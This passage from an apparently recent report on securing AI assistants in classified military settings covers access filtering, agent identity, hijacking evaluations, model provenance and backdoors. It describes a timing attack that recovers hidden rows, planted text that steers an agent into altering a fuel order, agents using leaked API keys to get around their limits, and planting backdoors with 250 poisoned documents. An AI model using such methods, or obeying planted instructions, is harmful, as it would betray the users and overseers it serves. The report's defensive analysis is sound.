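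*Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) compared a filter in the application with one in the database engine. Over 1,000 queries, the application's filter leaked data in two cases (0.2 per cent) because of a bug, and the engine's filter never did. That difference is too small to settle which is safer. The better argument for the engine is that every application has to go through it, so a programmer who forgets the filter in one application cannot cause a leak.

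Even inside the database engine, it matters whether permissions are checked before or after the search. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) describes an attack on PostgreSQL, a widely used database that can restrict each user to certain rows. To save time, PostgreSQL sometimes applies the user's search condition to the whole table first and checks permission only for the rows that match. If a hidden row matches, the user doesn't see it, but the answer takes slightly longer.

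An attacker can therefore ask whether any value lies in the lower half of a range, time the reply and halve the range again. Twenty such questions can identify one value among a million. Espiritu and Cash then combined conditions to link the recovered values into complete hidden records. They also recovered words and approximate text from the search engines Elasticsearch and OpenSearch by using the relevance scores of visible documents, which depended partly on hidden ones.

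They conclude that late filtering is "fundamentally flawed" where users can write such rich queries. PostgreSQL can force the permission check to run first, but then it often has to read the whole table. An attacker can do much less with a chatbot that only looks up similar passages than with an agent that writes its own database queries. Arceo and Narsing's guarantee does not cover timing attacks.

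Where good labels exist, a fixed rule is a better choice than asking a model to judge who may see what, as some designs do. *ARBITER* (2025) describes a model-based filter that performed much better than no filter, but Liu and colleagues report that it was right in only 85 per cent of 389 queries and scored slightly below a simple fixed filter. Another model-based filter missed about a quarter of confidential material when users left out the project's name. By contrast, the gate in *Privacy Conductor* never reads the request, so the wording cannot change its decision.

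### Answers, caches and memory

Once a model has read a forbidden passage, the remaining defence is to check its answer. *Contextual Candour* (2026) tested models that had sensitive material in their input and instructions about what each role was allowed to learn. Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, leaked in 46.5 per cent of cases. Having the same model filter its own answers in a second pass reduced this to 33.8 per cent, and using the stronger GPT-5.1 as the filter reduced it to 10.4 per cent. Training the small model specifically to follow the disclosure rules lowered the rate to 6.3 per cent, which would still be alarming if the information were the name of a source.

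Blocking copied wording achieves even less. Liu and colleagues built a guard that removed any run of eight words or word fragments matching a protected document, and it stopped all the longer copying they measured. But an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the last reply, still recovered 48.3 per cent of the hidden facts from one model. Of the 118 studies in the survey, 92 per cent reported better protection, but only 11 tested an attacker who could send repeated queries and learn from the replies.

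A cached answer can also reach someone who is not permitted to see the data behind it. Suppose an American officer asks about the convoy and the assistant caches the reply to save time. If the cache compares only the wording of questions, the British officer who asks the same thing will get the answer stored for the American, without any search or permission check. The cache has to match the reader's permissions as well as the question, and delete stored answers when a label changes or an officer loses access.

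Memory causes the same problem over a longer period, because a conversation can carry forward a passage that the user was allowed to see last week but may not be allowed to see now. Arceo and Narsing therefore recommend checking permission again at every turn. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, an unrestricted search of memory put material the user was not allowed to see into 82 per cent of 100,000 model inputs. When the system checked permission before ranking the results, none of 200,000 inputs contained such material. The system also found more of the permitted material, presumably because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results.

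A low leak rate can be misleading, though. *MemArena* (2026) tested whether memory assistants would keep a person's protected facts from the wrong people without a rule for each fact. The assistants often withheld a fact only because their search had not found it. In one system that the researchers could audit, the relevant conversation was missing from the top ten search results for 76.7 per cent of the 73 questions. Better search could make such a system leak more.

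### Permitted facts that add up to a secret

The ABAC rule tests one document at a time, so it can miss secrets that are revealed only when documents are combined, a problem called aggregation. Suppose the British officer may read a fuel delivery schedule, a list of cancelled leave and a harbour booking. All three are unclassified, but together they show when a ship will sail, which is SECRET. All three pass the check, and the least upper bound of their labels is unclassified. Every rule has worked as designed, but the answer is labelled unclassified when it should be SECRET.

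In the United States, Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the separate items do not. But someone has to spot the compilation first, and a library of 1,000 documents contains about 166 million possible groups of three, too many to review in advance. Until now, the effort of finding and comparing the pieces gave some protection. An assistant that searches the whole library for every question removes much of that protection.

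Officials can list the combinations they already know to be dangerous, and the software can refuse to give one reader all the parts. To do this, it must record what each reader has received, including in earlier conversations. It can also send a reviewer any answer that combines particular subjects, such as fuel and shipping dates. Neither measure stops two officers from pooling their answers or catches a combination that nobody has thought of. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) that faster declassification could give an adversary more pieces to put together.

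### Training on the documents instead

Retrieval keeps documents outside the model, where software can check their labels for each question, but training does not. During training, software runs a passage through the model, measures how well the model predicts each next word and slightly adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The software then adjusts the same weights for the next passage. Afterwards, no part of the model corresponds to the American report, so there is nothing to attach the report's label to. An organisation therefore has to handle the whole model at the level of its most restricted training data, and only people entitled to all of that data should use it.

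The Pentagon has nevertheless discussed letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data, according to a March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* report citing a US defence official. Until then, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, models had been allowed to read classified material but not be trained on it. The companies would work in secure environments, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need clearances to see it. The Pentagon planned to test the models on unclassified data first.

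Training might teach a model specialist habits that a few retrieved passages cannot, such as how analysts weigh one kind of sensor against another. In The News' *Can AI protect classified data?*, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies describes a "Catch-22" in which too much data creates a security risk and too little makes the AI less useful. Clearances for company staff reduce only part of that risk. A shared model trained on reports from human sources could still give a source's name to a logistics officer who holds a clearance but has no need to know it.

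Models can reproduce their training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, including names and phone numbers that appeared in only one training document. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output training text by asking it to repeat a single word forever, so teaching a model to behave well in conversation does not remove what it has memorised. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book. The models they tested had not memorised most books, however.

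These results don't give a leak rate for a model trained on intelligence reports, because famous books appear many times in training data and most reports would not. But a source's name needs to leak only once to do harm, and a failed attempt to extract it doesn't prove that it is absent from the model. The Pentagon has three main options.

| Option | Who can use it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
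| One trained model for each level | People entitled to everything in that model's training data | Expensive, and ignores need-to-know limits within a level |
| One base model with separate adapters | Each group uses the base model and its own adapter | The adapters themselves contain secrets |
| Retrieval only | Everyone on the network, with a check on every passage | Relies on correct labels, and the model gains no specialist training |

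An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers train on one group's documents and load on top of a shared model. It can carry a label like any other file, and the system can load it only for members of that group. The label covers the whole adapter, so everyone in the group must be entitled to see every document used to train it. Attackers also try to reconstruct documents from adapters, according to Liu and colleagues. Giving each group its own full model keeps their information further apart, but Arceo and Narsing judge one model per organisation too costly at scale.

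Retrieval also makes it easier to change suppliers. In September, Emil Michael said that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to others (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A document library can stay in place during such a move, but an adapter generally works only with the model it was trained for. Retrieval is the safer default for a headquarters whose staff have different rights to the same material. Training makes more sense for a small group with equal access, or on material that everyone on the network may read.

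The Pentagon is still working out what access vendors should have. On 27 October Michael asked an advisory board to study commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks, including how vendors could access customers' data there, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

### When AI helps to write the labels

Even a perfect permission check will release a secret document that is labelled unclassified. Feinberg's October pilot is meant to reduce labelling errors with the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force. Intelligence Community News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* describes the August notice, which asked companies for ideas for a system to manage classification rules and guidance from start to finish, so that the department could share data faster. Federal News Network's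 *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) was already reporting a rollout on 24 November.

In an original classification, a specially authorised official decides that a fact, such as the range of a new missile, is secret. Other staff make derivative classifications when they apply that decision to documents they write containing the fact. ExecutiveGov reports that ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all original decisions if the pilot succeeds. The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop, the publisher of Lawrence's article, which AI models the pilot would use.

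There is little public evidence on how well AI can do derivative classification. Gelbard and Hamilton tested several methods on declassified government documents in *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a 2025 report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. A language model called DeBERTa correctly identified just over 70 per cent of the TOP SECRET documents. It gave nearly three in ten of them too low a label, which is a more dangerous mistake than too high a label. The dataset was small, some of the scanned text was garbled, and the human labels used as the answer key may have been wrong. DeBERTa also dates from 2020, so a current model might do considerably better.

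Much higher accuracy would still leave many errors. If the headquarters' parent command labelled one million documents with 99 per cent accuracy, 10,000 labels would be wrong. If a fifth of those were too low, 2,000 documents would be open to people who should not see them, and the other 8,000 would be withheld from people who may need them. A document with too low a label might sit unread for years in an ordinary archive, but in a RAG library the assistant will fetch it as soon as somebody asks a relevant question.

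Spot checks would find few of these documents. Only one in 500 has too low a label, so reviewers would need to read about 1,500 documents chosen at random for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. It would be more efficient for them to review the documents the software is least certain about. If those made up a tenth of the collection and each took five minutes, the review would take more than 8,000 hours, or a year's work for four to five people. It would still miss errors the software made with high confidence.

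Wallin told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce both over-classification and under-classification, and he thinks most information is not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. He worries that AI could make mistakes faster and pass wrongly labelled material to allies with weaker security. Automation could also spread a single error further than a clerk who mislabels one report, because a wrong entry in one authoritative reference can put the same wrong label on every document that relies on it. Such errors are easier to correct if each label records the decision it came from, because the command can then find and relabel all the affected documents together. The command would also have to clear the old labels from the assistant's index, cache and memory.

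## How should an AI agent be identified and given permissions?

The planning assistant's library can enforce its access rules only if it can identify who is making each request. When an officer opens a report directly, the network can identify the officer. When the assistant fetches the same report, the library receives a request from a program, which might be working for an American logistics officer or for the British liaison officer. The assistant therefore needs its own identity, and each of its requests has to show whom the assistant is acting for and on what job. Existing standards can carry most of this information, but they cannot show whether the assistant is still following the officer's instructions or has started following an attacker's.

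### How people and programs get access

When a new officer arrives at the headquarters, security staff enrol the officer by checking their papers and clearance and creating a record. They then issue a credential, such as a smart card with a secret key inside. At login, the network authenticates the officer by sending the card a random number, which the card signs with the key, and checking the signature. The key never leaves the card. Access rules determine what the officer may read or do. An administrator revokes the permissions if the officer changes jobs, and the credential if the officer loses the card.

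Programs go through the same steps, usually with less care. An administrator creates a service account for the program and gives it a password or an API key, a long string of characters that the program sends with every request. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that organisations are repeating old mistakes with AI agents. An API key doesn't prove who is using it, and it typically gives access to everything the service offers. People leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where an agent may find one and use it to get around its own limits. Many people also give agents their own passwords.

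### Copies, sub-agents and new models

Unlike an officer, the assistant can run as many copies at once, and the headquarters might run 40 in the morning and three at midnight. If all 40 share a credential, an administrator can't cut off one misbehaving copy without stopping the other 39. Each copy needs its own credential, which software should issue when the copy starts and let expire when it stops. NIST notes that organisations often run short-lived agents without realising that the credentials should be short-lived too.

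Some agents also create sub-agents. The assistant might start one to read stock records and another to check which roads are open. If both inherit all the assistant's permissions, an attacker who misleads the road checker can use it to draft fuel orders. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to separate agents that coordinate, agents that read and agents that act. They would also stop an agent from changing its own permissions, and would let it pass permissions on without approval only if they expire at a set time and the chain of delegation is recorded.

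A supplier can replace the model behind the assistant while its name and credential stay the same. The Five Eyes agencies recommend attestation, in which an agent proves cryptographically that it is running the expected, unmodified code. This works for software on the headquarters' own machines, but if the model runs on a supplier's servers, attestation of the local program does not detect a change to the model. The identity record should at least include the model version, so that a new version prompts someone to review the permissions. In a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public what information an agent's identity should contain and whether it should change with each task.

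### One request from login to fuel order

Suppose that at 14:00 Captain Hall, an American logistics officer, asks the assistant to assess the threats to Thursday's convoy and order fuel for Depot 4. Two existing standards can be used to identify the assistant and limit what it may do. OAuth lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password. The program instead receives a token, a small signed record of what it may do. OAuth's token-exchange extension, published in 2020 as RFC 8693, lets a program swap one token for another with narrower permissions. SPIFFE defines cryptographic identities for running programs, and a companion program called SPIRE issues them.

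1. Hall logs in with a smart card. The identity service issues a signed token that names Hall and expires after an hour.
2. A copy of the assistant starts up and asks SPIRE for an identity. SPIRE checks with the operating system which program is asking and compares the result with a list of approved programs. The comparison can include a hash of the program's files. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived signed identity with a name such as spiffe://hq.example/planning-assistant/copy-7, so nobody has to store a password for the assistant.
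3. The assistant's software sends Hall's token and its own identity to a token service and asks for access to the supply system for this job.
4. The token service checks both signatures and confirms that Hall may use this agent. It then works out which permissions apply and issues a new token that lasts ten minutes.
5. The assistant's software sends the new token with each request. The supply system checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the token was meant for it, and then checks that the token allows the requested action.

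The new token answers the questions that the supply system needs to ask.

| Question | Field in the token | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the user? | sub | Captain Hall |
| Which agent is acting? | act | Planning assistant, copy 7 |
| For what task? | authorization_details | Convoy threats and fuel order, Depot 4, Thursday |
| Which system may accept it? | aud | Supply system |
| Until when? | exp | 14:10 |

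The task field comes from Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension. According to NIST, the extension grew out of concern that the permissions in ordinary tokens were too coarse. An ordinary permission might allow "write orders", while the task field can specify a depot and a maximum quantity. Token exchange also allows tokens without the agent field, but such a token would identify only Hall, and the supply system's records would show that Hall had drafted the order personally.

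Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it until it expires. An extension called DPoP ties the token to a secret key, which the assistant's software must use to sign each request, so a thief with only the token cannot use it. The software should keep the token and the key out of the model's input, since a model can repeat anything it has read. Expiry times also limit how long a token works after access is removed. If an administrator removes Hall's access at 14:03, a supply system that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting it for another seven minutes.

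Sub-agents make the chain harder to control. A token can list every agent that has handled the job, but under RFC 8693 only the current agent counts in the access decision. The token service therefore has to ensure that a sub-agent never gets more permissions than the agent that created it. According to NIST, Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, is meant to carry the details of the original request along the chain and reduce permissions at each handover.

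### Permissions that the user, agent and task share

At step 4, the token service should give the assistant only the permissions that Hall, the assistant and the task have in common. If U is what the user may do, A is what the agent may do for anyone and T is what the task requires, then:

effective permissions = U ∩ A ∩ T

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, the items that appear in every set. The table shows the sets for Hall's request and for the same request from the British liaison officer.

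| Permission | Hall (U) | British officer (U) | Assistant (A) | Task (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read stock records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the convoy assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the report from the American source | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Draft a fuel order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send a fuel order | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Read public news | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

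When Hall asks, the assistant may read the stock records, the convoy assessment and the American report, and may draft the order. Hall has to send the order, because the assistant can't send orders for anyone. When the British officer asks, the assistant loses access to the American report. It can't read public news in either case, because the job doesn't require it, and the restriction also keeps out planted articles.

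Now suppose the assistant uses one shared service account for everyone. The library and the supply system receive only the account's identity, so the effective permissions are A, whoever is asking. When the British officer asks about the convoy, the assistant reads the American report and includes it in the answer. Whenever one user needs access to something new, an administrator adds it to the account, and everyone else gains it too. When an officer leaves, the account's permissions don't change.

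Running the assistant under Hall's own account causes the opposite problem. Its effective permissions are then U, so it can do anything Hall can do, including sending fuel orders. NIST says this arrangement is common for agents on people's own computers because it is quick and convenient. However, it makes proving later whether the person or the agent took an action difficult.

Commercial services already support much of the rule. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a setup in which the agent passes on the user's identity without holding the user's credentials. Other services then enforce the user's access rights, and a fixed boundary limits what the agent's role can do.

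The task's set of permissions is the hardest to write. Administrators can define U and A in advance, but an agent may turn out to need another database halfway through a job. Booth and colleagues asked how anyone can establish least privilege when an agent's actions are not fully predictable. If the model requests extra permissions after reading outside material, an attacker who planted text in that material can influence the request. It is safer for people to write a permission template for each kind of job and for ordinary software to select one before the assistant reads anything. The assistant will then sometimes stop because the template lacks a permission it needs. It could ask Hall for permission each time, but NIST warns that people who get too many such requests start clicking "allow" without thinking.

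Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* describes a trial in which Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone use AI models to turn contracts into rules for access to their networks. A Vodafone manager said an agent could finish in a day what usually takes an engineer several weeks. The companies try each rule in a dry run, introduce it gradually, require a person to approve high-risk identity changes, and test the AI with deliberately conflicting or incomplete data. These precautions make sense for a contract that will last for years, but they would take too long for a fuel order that has to go out the same afternoon.

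The intersection rule also can't detect a secret that emerges only when the assistant combines permitted documents. Booth and colleagues also asked how to judge the sensitivity of combined data and whether the user may see the result.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy, a computer scientist, named the confused deputy problem in 1988, based on an incident with a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user who had no right to change the billing records asked the compiler to save some output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, even though it was acting on the user's request.

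The Five Eyes guidance describes a procurement agent that fails for a similar reason. The organisation gives the agent broad access to reduce friction and reviews its permissions only once, when it goes into service. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then uses the agent, through a compromised tool, to approve payments.

The intersection rule would stop part of this attack. Suppose a clerk may read contracts and request purchases, while the agent may read contracts, change them and approve payments. When the agent works for the clerk, it can only read contracts. An attacker's request to approve a payment fails, however it is worded, because the clerk may not approve payments.

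But the agent might be working for the finance director when the compromised tool returns its malicious text. The director is allowed to approve payments, so limiting the agent to the user's permissions no longer stops the attack, and the outcome depends on which permissions the task includes. A request to summarise the contracts includes no permission to pay anyone, so the attack fails. If the director asked the agent to pay this month's invoices, the attacker may be able to add one.

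The token service or the target system also has to check each request against the rule. In another Five Eyes scenario, a customer-support agent checks its permissions at start-up and stores the results. After an attacker takes over its scheduling component, the agent keeps relying on those results to use sensitive account functions that should have required a new check. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

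### Hijacking an agent with valid credentials

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how often attackers could take control of an agent through the data it reads. CAISI first released the results in January 2025. It tested an agent based on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks with hidden instructions that Microsoft also used to test FIDES.

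In AgentDojo's simulated office, the strongest existing attack on the model tested succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using some of the office tasks, and the best of these succeeded 81 per cent of the time on tasks kept back for the final test. Testing a model only against attacks its developers have already seen can therefore be misleading. The new attacks also worked in the simulated bank, travel agency and messaging service, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system.

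Repeating an attack also made it more likely to succeed. Across five harmful tasks that CAISI examined, including running a malicious program and emailing a login code to a stranger, the average success rate rose from 57 per cent after one attempt to 80 per cent after 25. With an independent 57 per cent chance of success on each attempt, almost every attack would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts, so the agent must have resisted some attacks consistently. The average also doesn't reflect how much harm each task would do. Attempts to make the agent run the malicious program often succeeded and would let an attacker launch further attacks from the user's computer, while attempts to steal large amounts of data succeeded less often but would do great damage.

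Claude 3.5 Sonnet is two years old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published about a year later, covers 13 leading models. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack the models and succeeded at least once against each. Because each model faced roughly 19,000 attempts on average, this result shows only that none was immune. Some models were much easier to hijack than others, and the more capable ones were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, so an attacker could develop an attack on a well-defended public model, then use it against an older model on a military network.

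A hijacked agent keeps its valid credentials, and a signature can prove which program sent a request but not what caused the program to send it. Suppose Hall asks the assistant to check the news about a port and then draft an order for 20,000 litres of fuel, so this time the task does include public news. A planted article leads the assistant to draft an order for 40,000 litres instead. The supply system would accept the order because the token is genuine and unexpired, names Hall and copy 7, and allows a fuel order for Depot 4.

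The Five Eyes agencies recommend that organisations sign authorised commands and protect task definitions against tampering. If Hall sets a limit of 25,000 litres and the token service includes it in the signed token, the supply system can reject the order for 40,000. It would still accept an order for 25,000 litres when the depot needs only 20,000. Limits like this reduce the damage from a hijacking, while the information-flow defences in FIDES and CaMeL are designed to prevent the planted text from steering the agent.

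### What governments are building

The Five Eyes guidance gives the most specific instructions. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, with its own keys or certificates, and an entry in a trusted registry that links it to an authorised role. Systems should refuse any agent or key not in the registry, and staff should regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running. Before each privileged action, the agent should prove its identity again, and a central service should decide whether to allow the request. A complete registry would be hard for the Pentagon to achieve, since even the public counts of agents on GenAI.mil disagree. Although a registry can expose unknown agents, these checks will not stop a registered agent from obeying a planted instruction.

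NIST's effort is broader and slower. In its February concept paper, NIST asked about identification, authentication, permissions, record-keeping and prompt injection, and proposed a laboratory demonstration with commercial products. It concentrated on agents within an organisation, where managers have more control, and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. A headquarters whose contractors run their own ordering agents would also need that later work. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

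In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. On 27 October, Booth (2026) and colleagues at NIST and MITRE published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. As summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should be traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The principles also call for separating an agent's permissions from its decisions about what to attempt. According to NIST, stopping a confused deputy (a program tricked into misusing its authority) takes several of the principles together, including access decisions that always give the same answer to the same request. Ordinary software can guarantee that consistency, unlike a language model.

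NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. The OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry body that develops identity standards, described a similar gap in its response to NIST, between the detailed access controls that agents need and those that organisations have installed. In mid-November, the NIST centre in charge, the NCCoE, still listed the work as "Soliciting Comments" on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now have to use for AI.) The centre plans to publish a guide with working examples, but its demonstration was still being planned.

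In August, Doug Cossa, the US intelligence community's chief information officer, said the government had no single identity system across agencies that could cover AI agents, according to Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026). His office was developing a common service for people, devices and agents, and planned to start pilots in working environments in the autumn. Agencies would still need detailed access rules, which Cossa described as the other half of zero trust.

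Cossa also argued that agents are in tension with least privilege. Zero trust gave users as little access as possible, he said, whereas agencies now give an agent "everything it needs to be operating independently". The two are compatible in principle, because least privilege also means giving a program what its task needs. But nobody knows in advance what an independent agent will need, so the easy choice is to give it broad access and leave that access in place. The alternative is to issue narrow, short-lived permissions as the job develops, which requires an identity service that every agency recognises and that responds quickly.

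The Pentagon is trying to replace its identity system. *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that DISA, the Pentagon's network agency, asked companies on 6 November to propose a prototype that would work on the unclassified network at Impact Level 5 and on SIPRNet at Level 6. Proposals were due by 30 November. DISA has until September 2027 to provide a department-wide service up to the secret level, and the department's own zero-trust deadline is the end of that month. Mitchell reports nothing about AI agents in the public notice, but DISA has restricted access to its detailed requirements.

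The faults that DISA wants to fix would also hamper agents. Its user directories are fragmented, and its older access software can't evaluate a user's attributes dynamically, which the intersection rule requires. The link that lets staff use systems outside their own service has "severe latency". A person who opens ten files a day might put up with a half-second delay for each check, but an agent that makes 300 requests for one job would spend two and a half minutes waiting. Its developers would be tempted to have it store the answers and skip later checks, as the customer-support agent did.

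## How can a buyer know where a model came from and what is in it?

Even if the assistant's identity record includes its model version, the headquarters still doesn't know who trained the model or what data it was trained on. Buyers of ordinary software have a similar problem because most programs contain code from many sources. These buyers use inventories, signatures, scans and supplier statements to deal with it. The same methods work for a model's files but reveal little about its behaviour, which depends on training data the buyer usually can't see.

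| What the buyer wants to know | What helps | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file the supplier released? | A digital signature | Anything wrong with the file before the supplier signed it |
| Does it contain known malicious code? | A scan | Malicious code that nobody has reported yet |
| Does the model behave as the supplier claims? | Tests, and searches for planted behaviour | Behaviour that appears only in situations nobody tested |

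### What buyers check in ordinary software

Suppose the headquarters buys a program to track fuel stocks. Its developers wrote some of the code and took the rest from free libraries, which use other libraries in turn. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists all these components in a form that other software can read. The US cyber security agency, CISA, and 17 partners from countries including France and India updated the recommended contents in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). For each component, the list should give the name, version, producer, licence, identifiers and hash, and show which other component includes it. The new version covers every layer of components, whereas the 2021 version covered only the top layer.

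If researchers find a flaw in a compression library, the headquarters can search its SBOMs for every program that contains the library. The producer of the fuel program may then publish an advisory saying that its program never uses the faulty part, so staff can patch other programs first. However, an SBOM is only useful if it is complete. CISA notes that a signature on an SBOM shows who signed it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is accurate.

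The supplier also signs the program itself, but it may unknowingly sign a file that attackers have altered. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had inserted a back door into network software from the American company SolarWinds while the company was building it. SolarWinds then signed the software and sent it to thousands of customers, including US government agencies. Build provenance, a signed record of which source code and tools produced a file, helps detect this kind of attack. The system that builds the software also makes this record, so attackers who control that system can falsify it. Some projects therefore have independent people rebuild the program from the same source code and check that the hashes match.

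Vulnerability scanners compare a program's components with databases of known flaws, and malware scanners look for known malicious code. An attestation is a supplier's formal statement that it followed secure development practices. It does not show what is in a particular file, and the buyer often cannot verify it.

### What the Pentagon had in place

The Pentagon began rapidly adopting AI before it had finished putting these practices in place for ordinary software. In September 2022 the White House budget office told federal agencies to collect attestations from their software suppliers. The final deadlines were June 2024 for critical software and September 2024 for the rest. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The DoD's FY 2024 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2025), in October 2024 the Pentagon still had no complete inventory of the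 third-party software covered by the rule and no estimated date for collecting the missing attestations.

The public version redacts the estimated amount of software and the number of attestations collected, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap was. In reply, the Pentagon's chief information officer objected to publicly dividing software into "critical" and "non-critical", because this could point attackers to important systems. The department had also run into possible conflicts with its contracts. It planned a programme of independent verification and continuous monitoring, partly because suppliers' own statements have limits as evidence. The DoD Office of Inspector General accepted this approach but kept its recommendations open pending evidence that the department had carried them out. In January 2026, the budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement and let agencies choose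 their own checks.

The advisory is about ordinary software and describes the situation two years ago, so it is only indirect evidence about AI today. But an organisation without a full list of its programs will also struggle to list the models inside them, especially when suppliers add AI features to products the organisation already uses.

### Signing a model and listing its parts

A large model arrives as a set of files. Most contain weights, and others hold settings, such as the template that separates the user's text from the operator's rules. To sign the model, the supplier computes a hash of each file, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. The buyer checks the signature and the hashes before loading the model, and can repeat the check each time the server starts. The signature has to cover the settings too, because an attacker can change how the model behaves by editing them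 alone.

Some model files can also contain ordinary malicious code. Files in the older "pickle" format, common in Python, can run commands when someone opens them. Scanners search for suspicious commands, but a format such as safetensors is safer because it stores the numbers without code. The program that loads and runs the model still needs its own SBOM and scans.

An ordinary SBOM may leave out a model's weights, because CISA lets SBOMs omit files that aren't code. CISA notes that AI may need further fields but does not add them. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together cyber security agencies from the seven countries and the European Commission, published a voluntary list of such fields in May. The list has seven groups of fields, shown here with invented entries for the planning assistant.

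| Group | Some of the fields | Entry for the planning assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The list itself | Author, version, date, signature | Supplier's security team, version 1.2 |
| Whole system | Components, data flows, intended use | Language model, document library and supply-system connection, for logistics planning |
| Models | Producer, version, hash, lineage, training methods, licence | 70-billion-parameter model, adapted from a named open model |
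| Datasets | Origin, collection method, hash, sensitivity, licence | Public web pages, licensed manuals and artificial supply orders |
| Infrastructure | Supporting software, hardware list | Server software and graphics processors |
| Security | Controls, certifications, known vulnerabilities | Input filters, access controls and a link to the supplier's advisories |
| Performance | Security tests, uptime, response time | Results of prompt-injection tests |

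The lineage field records which earlier model the supplier started from. If researchers find a back door in that earlier model, the headquarters can tell that its assistant may have inherited it. The group considered a field for how much an AI system can decide on its own, but left it out. For an agent, the list should also cover outside tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so they can end up using an unsafe tool more than a safe one.

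The dataset entries are much harder to check than the model's hash. A supplier can truthfully write "public web pages" without knowing what every page contained. A dataset hash is little use to a buyer who can't obtain the dataset. Even if the buyer had all the data, retraining a large model to check the supplier's account could cost millions of dollars, and small differences in the calculations would usually produce different weights. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group acknowledges that such a list does not improve security by itself and has to feed into tools that find and manage vulnerabilities.

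### How little poisoned data is needed

A model with no malicious code can still have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can plant one by adding harmful examples to the training data (data poisoning). Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

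Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also varied the amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models.

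Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared and write normally otherwise. They measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

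The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, with an increase of more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or word fragments, out of the 260 billion used to train the largest model:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

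A hidden instruction to double fuel orders for one depot would harm the headquarters much more than gibberish, but the study doesn't show that 250 documents could plant one. Souly and colleagues planted a more harmful backdoor during fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. An attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which usually comes from a smaller group of people than web text does.

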